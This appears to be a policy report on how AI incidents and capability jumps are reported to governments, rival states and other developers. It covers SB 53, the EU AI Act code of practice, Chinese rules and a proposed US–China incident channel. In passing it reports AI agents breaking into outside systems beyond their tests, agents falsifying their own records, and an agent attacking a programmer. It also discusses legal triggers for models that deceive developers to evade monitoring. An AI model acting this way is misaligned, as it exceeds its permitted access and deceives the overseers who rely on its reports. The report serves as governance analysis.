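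The last row gives the time from 28 July, when Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and simplified AES, to the American warning of 2 December. Anyone who read the July results could have guessed that stronger models would find more weaknesses, but could not have reliably predicted when. The companies may already have found some of them by July. Even so, tests in a particular field are the most useful of the four, because they show officials what to protect.

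### Whether to tell a rival

Britain heard about the findings through a private channel. There is no public sign that China heard anything before the announcement on 2 December, and the case for telling China is much harder to make.

Silence is risky because the secret may get out. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that both companies' security is at or slightly below the third level on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale. That is enough to stop ordinary criminals but not foreign spies. American intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, according to VandeHei. A government that learned of a hidden advance by stealing it might suspect that its rival had already read its messages and was hiding something worse. It would also lack the reassurance that a notice might have offered.

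But a state that announces a new ability may reveal something its rival could not have seen, whereas announcing a missile launch reveals little that the rival's radar would not soon detect. Even knowing that a weakness exists is valuable, because researchers search harder and with better models once they know there is something to find. China already knows that much from the public warning. Naming the algorithm would narrow the search, and the first country to succeed could read messages that its spies had stored.

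The public advice was a reasonable compromise. Everyone, including China, learned what to replace these methods with but not how to attack them. Chinese banks presumably use some of the same methods and can follow the advice as easily as American ones. This compromise works only when people can protect themselves without learning the secret. If a model learned to design a dangerous virus, advice specific enough to prepare a vaccine might also show an attacker which virus to make.

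The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the US agencies expect such capabilities to come into widespread use, including by criminals and foreign adversaries. In September the NSA and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. A sender gives up less by sending a notice if a rival is likely to make the same discovery soon.

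### Sabotage and restraint

The worst response to a notice would be an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of that AI or lost it, so the rivals would have a reason to stop it. They could begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage of the training process and cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. If every major power knew that the others could do this, none would risk a dash for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, the paper proposes that states make clear what would provoke each response and build large data centres away from cities.

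The threat works only if rivals can tell when someone is getting close. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) disputes that they can. Spies and satellites can count data centres and chips, but a better algorithm may produce a jump in capability without any visible change. A state could then miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Suppose a rival watches 20 large training projects a year, one of which is dangerous. If it recognises a dangerous project 70 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects a harmless one 20 per cent of the time, it will on average suspect 0.7 dangerous projects and 3.8 harmless ones. If it attacked every project it suspected, about five in six of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

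Defenders of the theory can reply that the largest projects will need enormous data centres for some time, and that fear of discovery alone may make a state hold back. But the cryptography findings support Arnold's view, because the companies made them in secret with unreleased models, and no satellite photograph of a data centre could have shown that the computers inside were working on codes.

A simple calculation shows how a notice could either provoke an attack or prevent one. A rival that cares only about its own losses gains from sabotage if

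p × s × L > C

where p is the probability that the project would give its owner a decisive advantage, s is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, L is the rival's loss if it happened, and C is the cost of the attack, including retaliation. With invented values of 0.5 for s, 100 for L and 10 for C, sabotage pays once p exceeds 20 per cent. A notice of a large advance might raise the rival's estimate from 10 to 30 per cent and so cause the attack. If the notice came with convincing evidence that the sender had stopped short of the dangerous step, the estimate might fall to 5 per cent.

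Credible restraint requires such evidence. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat deters only if it comes with a promise that whoever complies will be safe. Each side must therefore be able to show that it is holding back, and must believe that the other will leave it alone if it does.

The events of 2026 show how hard this would be. The Trump administration asked the developers to pause their work on cryptography, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reads the joint statement as confirming that both companies are still running tests. In the statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also said they had restricted access to the findings,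 tightened security and added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Nobody in Beijing could check any of this, and a pause in one kind of mathematics is nearly invisible because the same computers can be used for other work.

Restraint is easier to demonstrate when it limits something outsiders can measure, such as the number of chips in a data centre or its electricity use. Inspectors could check more, but they might also learn secrets or the best places to attack. A pause would also have delayed the discovery of weaknesses that defenders need to know about. For cryptography, a promise not to exploit a weakness would be more useful than a promise not to look for one, but even harder to verify.

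The risk of sabotage also depends on when the notice arrives. Bombing a data centre might stop a training project, but it would not erase a mathematical discovery that people in several organisations already know. Telling a rival about a completed finding therefore carries less risk of sabotage than telling it about a project that is still running.

### Likelihood, severity and warning time

Jumps that surprise governments are now common. Mythos and the cryptography findings came within a year of each other, and at the current rate of progress another jump is very likely within the next year. Most will probably do little lasting harm. A jump that leads to catastrophe is much less likely, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability. Saeri and colleagues' figure of 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is too broad to use here.

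The severity of a sudden capability jump depends on what follows it. If criminals could break the codes that protect payments and software updates, losses could plausibly pass $100 billion, and some people would die when hospitals and power grids failed. A comparable jump in biology could kill millions. A jump to AI that people could not control might be impossible to reverse, and a war to prevent such a jump could be nearly as bad.

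This route gives the longest warning of the four when the developer tests its models and reports what it finds. The United States had months to prepare for the cryptographic weaknesses, compared with minutes in a nuclear false alarm and no time when OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal. That advantage belonged to the country where the discovery was made. If a Chinese laboratory had found the weaknesses first and kept them secret, Washington might not have known it needed to hurry.

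## What developers report to governments and to one another

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before anything went wrong. Most AI reporting rules don't apply that early. California and the European Union require reports of incidents, which usually don't include dangerous discoveries inside a laboratory.

### California's four triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about four kinds of "critical safety incident":

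- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or copies them, and this causes death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers that hold what a model has learned, so a thief who copies them can run the model.)
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

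A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm, so it mostly applies after somebody has been hurt.

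Late amendments narrowed some of the reporting triggers to incidents that cause harm, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. As a result, if spies copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it learned that someone had been injured. It might never learn this, because the spies would be running the model on their own computers.

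The first big test came in July 2026. According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception trigger came closest. The official spoke before METR published evidence that agents had falsified parts of their records, and the agents were being tested on hacking, not deception. To apply that trigger, the state would also have had to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the law gives no way to measure.

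Later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta about agents that entered other organisations' systems did not meet the threshold either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company wanted the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation, when most of its agents' break-ins had happened.

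SB 53 gives officials some information before anyone is hurt. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Incident reports and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, which should make companies more candid, but outsiders cannot check what they report. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents by 1 January 2027.

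Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and argues that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. States that copy the law also copy its triggers, so the wording of those triggers now matters outside California too.

### Europe's shorter deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

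| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers dates, victims, the chain of events and the developer's response, as far as the developer knows them. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of the incident's resolution. This staging is sensible because the developer can warn others before it finishes its investigation.

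The Code's entry on theft of weights does not mention injury, and it even covers a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. But the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. A company could therefore argue that a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a serious incident, even though the Code sets a deadline for reporting it. The Commission could settle this with a sentence of guidance.

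A second dispute concerns where the law applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while the Code covers a model's whole life cycle. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the company reported more than the Act required. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach.

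The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official saying that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. Anthropic's case involved Claude models that had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI rules on 2 August 2026 and was making inquiries by October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these inquiries as the first test of that power. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, formal investigations could open in December, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The maximum would be $900 million for a company with sales of $30 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per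 violation.

The Act also contains a separate duty to report incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, but it has little practical effect yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments published in July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay does not affect the duty on developers of general-purpose models.

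### China's rules, and the American accord

China's deadlines are shorter still, but they come from general cybersecurity rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in September 2025 and which took effect that November. The rules sort incidents into four grades and require reports for all but the lowest. The second-lowest grade includes leaks of personal data on more than a million people and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other companies have four.

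| | California | EU Code of Practice | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developer of the model | Developer of the model | Operator of the affected network |
| First deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 2 to 15 days | 1 to 4 hours in most cases |
| Who receives it | State emergency office | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Cyberspace authorities, police or the sector's regulator |
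| Theft of weights without injury | Not covered | Covered, but open to dispute | Covered if the incident is serious enough |

The first row matters most for runaway agents. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report quickly, but it might not know where the attack came from. The developer would probably have no duty to report under these measures, because its own network was undamaged. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers to stop unlawful content, correct the model and inform the authorities. But those rules concern content that services provide to the public, and would not clearly apply to an agent in a private test.

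The United States has no federal equivalent. In September 2026 developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those commitments cover how companies check themselves, not when they must report incidents, though an auditor may find incidents a company has missed.

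A reporting deadline that starts when a developer records an incident can't shorten any delay before that. A five-day deadline, counted from the day OpenAI recorded its agent's break-in at Medicare, would have cut at most 24 days from the 92 that passed before the Australian prime minister's office knew. Under the EU's rules, the report would have gone to EU authorities in Brussels rather than to the Australian government.

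### Eight criteria and ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) asked whether rules like these catch the incidents they are meant to. They compared AI laws with older reporting systems in health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response.

| Criterion | Question |
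|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm reached a severe level? |
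| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others may share? |

An assessor works through the questions in order, then decides whether to escalate the incident to other countries, send a less urgent alert, or discard it as needing no international response. The team applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied the details to see when the decision would change.

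Five incidents led to escalation: the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code, sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a set of Russian influence campaigns, and a network of websites that published Russian propaganda for AI models to learn from. Two others led to alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code.

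One of the three discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian police had broken up. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the case failed the first question and was never assessed on the third, about weapons of mass destruction. The order of the questions is a weakness, because a warning would be most useful early in an investigation, when officials will often not know whether AI helped.

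Another excluded case was a school shooting. OpenAI had allegedly flagged the attacker's violent conversations beforehand without telling the authorities. The case was excluded because AI had not caused the attack, although a warning to the police might have prevented it. The remaining case, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, was excluded because the criteria ruled out military uses.

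Ten incidents are too few to show how reliable the criteria are, and the people who designed the test also did the scoring. Some results clearly depended on judgement. The deepfakes and the psychological harm both led to escalation because of their combined severity, yet neither reached the "severe" level in any single category when the team followed the scale's written descriptions. Because the test used only incidents that had already attracted attention, it can show what the rules miss but not how many harmless events they would flag.

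### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues trace the failures they found to four features of existing rules. The first is that reporting depends on confirmed harm, even when the danger comes earlier. They identify SB 53's deception trigger as the only one in either law that clearly applies without confirmed harm. They slightly overstate SB 53's coverage because they quote a definition from its whistleblower section, which also counts theft of weights that damages property. Under the reporting duty, the theft must result in death or bodily injury.

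Developers can also miss serious problems by judging each incident alone. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might rate as minor or substantial harm, but the combined harm from millions was severe. Similarly, 20 small escapes by runaway agents may reveal more danger than one spectacular escape if they share a cause. Under the EU's Code, a developer may combine similar serious incidents in one report, but no provision states that several minor incidents can add up to a serious one. EU financial rules already require banks to add up computer failures that share a root cause.

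Some triggers are also hard to apply under pressure. An engineer deciding whether an AI system has infringed fundamental rights under EU law would first have to know which obligations apply and what would breach them. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but they leave out a great deal of harm. The EU's financial rules are a compromise, with several lower thresholds that include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

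Finally, the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such a problem has no single start date. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal level and requiring a report when the figure rises well above it, as banks do with fraud losses. These mental health problems have little to do with sudden catastrophe, but the same method could track how often agents try to leave their test environments. A sharp rise would be worth reporting even if every attempt failed.

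### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The case for earlier reporting triggers is strongest when whoever notices the danger will not see the resulting harm. A developer may notice that someone has stolen a model or received useful advice from one about a biological weapon. Any attack would come months later, perhaps in another country, where investigators may not know that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues favour reporting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result.

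Their model is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require a government to notify the organisation within 24 hours of identifying even one case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. The government does not have to show that anyone else is in danger. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether each one is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If they answer yes to at least two of these questions, the government must notify the organisation.

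A list of AI events that must always be reported would need to name events almost as specific as diseases. Smallpox suits automatic reporting unusually well because it no longer occurs naturally, a laboratory can confirm it, and one case shows that something has gone badly wrong. Theft of a leading model's weights has some of the same qualities. "Loss of developer control" is much harder to define, since it could mean 700 agents attacking a company or one agent opening a web page it should not have opened. Help with a biological weapon could likewise be anything from a textbook fact to the solution to a problem that had stopped a trained scientist.

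Developers have reasons to resist such a list. They hold most of the evidence and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report it. California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI published its account of the July attack, and a company that expects the same treatment will read any vague reporting trigger narrowly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Aviation goes further by conducting investigations to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame, which helps explain why pilots report near misses. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires anyone to report near misses.

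### The opposite error

Wider triggers catch more dangers, but they also produce false alarms. Suppose that developers record 1,000 anomalies in a year, of which one is a real danger. A test recognises 90 per cent of real dangers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. On average it will produce:

1 × 0.90 + 999 × 0.05 = 0.90 + 49.95 ≈ 51 alarms

Only 0.90 ÷ 50.85, or about 1.8 per cent, of those alarms are real. The test is fairly accurate, but harmless anomalies are so much more common that they cause nearly all the alarms. The satellite warnings that Stanislav Petrov received in 1983 posed the same problem.

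Whether 51 alarms are too many depends on what people do with them. Suppose the real danger would cost $10 million if nobody caught it, and checking an alarm costs $10,000. Checking all 51 would cost about $510,000 and prevent an expected loss of $9 million, so it would be well worth doing even though 98 per cent of the checks would find nothing. But if a company suspended a service after every alarm, at a cost of $1 million each time, the total would be $51 million, far more than the danger itself would cost.

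This is the main argument for tiers, which begin with a less disruptive response to many alarms and reserve the more disruptive one for a few. In the next table, a second check is as accurate as the first, and the service is suspended only if both raise an alarm.

| | One test | Two tests in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that lead to a suspension | 51 | About 3 |
| Share that are real | 1.8% | 24% |
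| Chance of catching the danger | 90% | 81% |
| Cost of suspensions | $51 million | $3.3 million |
| Expected loss prevented | $9 million | $8.1 million |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but makes missing the real danger more likely. The figures assume that the two checks fail independently. Agents falsified records in July, and if both checks relied on falsified records, the second would add very little.

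For reporting, the lowest tier could be a log of anomalies that developers keep and outsiders can inspect. Developers would send provisional reports of events that look serious to a technical office within a few days. They would notify senior officials at once of any event on a short list. The EU's Code already sets deadlines by type of harm, and China grades incidents by size, but neither has a separate tier for near misses. The Code covers data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

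The Frontier Model Forum worries that broad triggers would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. This is therefore a good reason to staff the lower tiers properly, but a weaker reason to leave out near misses. Tiers also need someone with the authority to move a report up. Otherwise an early alert can lead to no action, as OpenAI's did in June.

### What companies tell one another

Developers can share some warnings without involving a government. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues described six proposals in the proceedings. The table lists them alongside the closest arrangements that existed by late 2026.

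| Proposal in 2023 | Closest arrangement by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The incident channel between the United States and China |
| Sharing information about incidents | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and cases that companies publish |
| Documents describing each model and its risks | Now a legal duty in California when a developer releases a model |
| Marks showing that AI made an image or text | An EU legal duty, extended to older systems on 2 December 2026 |
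| Joint attempts to break models' safeguards, and crisis exercises | Tests by government institutes and outside groups |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Occasional tests of one company's models by another |

Most of the proposals have progressed further than the 2021 proposals for military AI, probably because companies could start several of them without waiting for a treaty. The documents describing models have progressed the furthest. They help readers learn what a developer tested before release, but they can't replace a warning because companies publish them on their own schedule rather than in response to an event.

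The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats from attackers and worrying capabilities. This helps against attackers who divide a task among several companies' models. It also allows a company to share an early warning sign that no law would require it to report. But the exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm it has prevented. The Forum's members are also mostly large American companies. They do not include DeepSeek, whose cheap models the attackers of autumn 2026 preferred.

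In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety evaluations on each other's publicly available models. Anthropic found some OpenAI models more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, including work on biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure. A competitor's strong motive to look for faults makes it a good examiner, but also makes companies reluctant to give it their unreleased models, where the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first.

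Outside assessors can see more. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. Both companies can redact some confidential material. OpenAI can also ask to delay publication, while Anthropic has promised not to veto METR's reports. These terms look better than those of METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, that investigation covered only 18 days of events, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

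Assessors inside a company can help it notice more incidents, which a reporting deadline cannot do. Suppose a developer notices half of its serious incidents and reports 80 per cent of those on time, so that the government hears promptly about 40 per cent. If the developer reported every incident it noticed on time, that would rise to 50 per cent. If assessors instead helped it notice 80 per cent of incidents, the government would hear promptly about 64 per cent, even with no improvement in punctuality. In most cases, assessors still need the company's consent to gain access. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties.

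### Which dangers the rules reach

Reporting rules work best for accidents, because a developer that has found an incident can usually recognise its own model. For a runaway agent, the most useful current rule is the EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, provided that the Commission wins the argument about testing before release. California's law would apply mainly after an accident had injured someone.

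Misuse is harder to cover. The Code applies if a model contributes to a serious cyberattack, even indirectly, but developers cannot report attacks that use open-weight models they have no way to monitor. Some campaigns leave no evidence that any developer could find. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists, rather than AI companies, uncovered some state-run influence campaigns. The most serious gap concerns biological weapons. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a report when a model has given a user dangerous help but no harm has followed yet, although a warning may only be able to prevent an epidemic at that point.

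Incident reporting mostly does not cover capability jumps. California's quarterly summaries come closest, but a company that discovered a way to weaken encryption the day after sending one might not send the next for almost three months. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes, or is certain to pass, a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. Officials therefore learn early that a large model exists, but not what it can do.

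Of the routes to catastrophe, these rules cover miscalculation least. The EU's Act excludes military and national security uses, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo would not have triggered either law. Even if a developer promptly reports that a runaway agent has attacked a foreign government's networks, the rules don't require the regulator who receives the report to tell that government the attack was an accident.

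## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By early December they had published little about it beyond their intention to create it. Two proposals from an American think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describe how it might work.

### Three summits

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At first the talks on AI were mainly about misuse. In May, South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. China's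 foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the governments, but it did not begin until September.

By the time Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade talks, in New York on 20 September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and the agenda had expanded to include accidents. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that on 21 September Bessent listed runaway agents and non-state actors among the main risks. Bessent also blamed OpenAI's managers for the Hugging Face attack and said AI companies could slow down whenever they liked.

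Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue and the channel in Washington later that week. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi also reached an understanding on military AI at the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, which the public knows about mostly from Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his television interview of the following day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because it would let a drone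 open fire by itself in a small clash. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

### What the two governments wrote

The September announcements agree on the main points but differ in their wording.

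| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To discuss risks and benefits | To discuss risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A two-way channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in major military actions, according to Bessent | AI should stay under human control, with no mention of limits on weapons |

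The Trump administration calls AI of every kind "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so an "SI incident" sounds alarming even if it involves only an ordinary programming agent on the wrong website. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term but kept using its own, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. The channel's staff will need to agree on a translation, since a Chinese official could reasonably mistake a report of a minor "super intelligence incident" for an emergency.

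The Chinese text on military AI is vaguer than Bessent's account. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that neither version specifies whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Xi and Joe Biden reached an agreement in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that agreement to conventional forces, but China has not publicly confirmed his account.

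The governments also disagree about how the channel fits into global AI governance. On 28 September a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the arrangement was closer to the American approach, which favours narrow warning systems between particular countries. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路*, the spokesman replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI, but that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly. Trump rejects global regulation of AI, so a narrow channel between the two countries may be all that both positions allow.

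China's commerce ministry promised another session of the dialogue before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. Neither government appears to have since announced that the session took place. The officials may have met quietly or postponed it, perhaps until Trump and Xi meet again in Miami in mid-December.

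Most of the details the channel needs to work are still undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. The governments also have not announced any new duties for companies.

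Staffing may be the hardest of these to settle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that help oversee advanced AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for either model testing or diplomacy. China has a similar problem. For now, Bessent and He, whose main business is trade, handle the dialogue. They can reach their presidents quickly, but neither runs an agency that could read an AI agent's logs.

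### A narrow line and a standing dialogue

Elmgren and Koh propose the narrower IAPS design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the May summit. It is a voluntary line between civilian agencies that would carry technical facts about incidents and commit neither side to any action. Staff would also exchange routine messages between emergencies, so they would know that the line worked and who was at the other end.

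Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Their examples include criminals stealing a leading model and an AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries.

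The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from CAISI, which already tests models for the government. The department also runs the American nuclear notification centre, where a diplomat is in charge and a senior military officer is deputy. An AI centre could copy this arrangement, with a deputy from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead so that messages reached technical staff sooner.

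Elmgren and Koh exclude hostile acts that are clearly the work of a state. They want the channel to deal only with dangers both governments share, not with assigning blame or exchanging intelligence. This limit is sensible. If the American government had used the channel in 2025 to report the Chinese spies who were using Claude, Beijing would have denied the charge, and the staff would have had to manage an argument instead of an incident. Officials who expect accusations also have a reason to stop answering the channel.

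But the exclusion can apply only once somebody knows who is responsible. Nobody may know in the first hours of a break-in, when a message could do the most good. The staff would therefore have to accept reports of unexplained incidents, including some that later turn out to be espionage.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a broader design that takes its format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. In the AI version, officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents. Subgroups would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists on both civilian and military matters. Existing defence talks would deal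 with military AI in the physical world, which presumably includes drones and uncrewed ships.

| Route | Notification line | Standing dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Covered if it needs an urgent, large-scale response | Covered, with a review afterwards |
| Misuse | Covered if non-state actors are responsible | Covered at least to the same extent |
| Miscalculation | Only where an accident or a crime might look like an attack | Also covers military AI |
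| Capability jump | Not covered until it causes an incident | Officials could raise it in routine exchanges |

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests that the dialogue cover misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider systemic risks. The first two closely match the narrower American design, so the scope of a basic line may not be very controversial.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The next table applies these triggers and the IAPS definition to four events, as if each had crossed from one country to the other.

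| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious harm | IAPS definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads files on a health statistics portal | Yes | No | No |
| 700 agents attack a company and steal passwords | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Agent shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Criminals copy a leading model | No | Not yet | Yes, as one of its examples |

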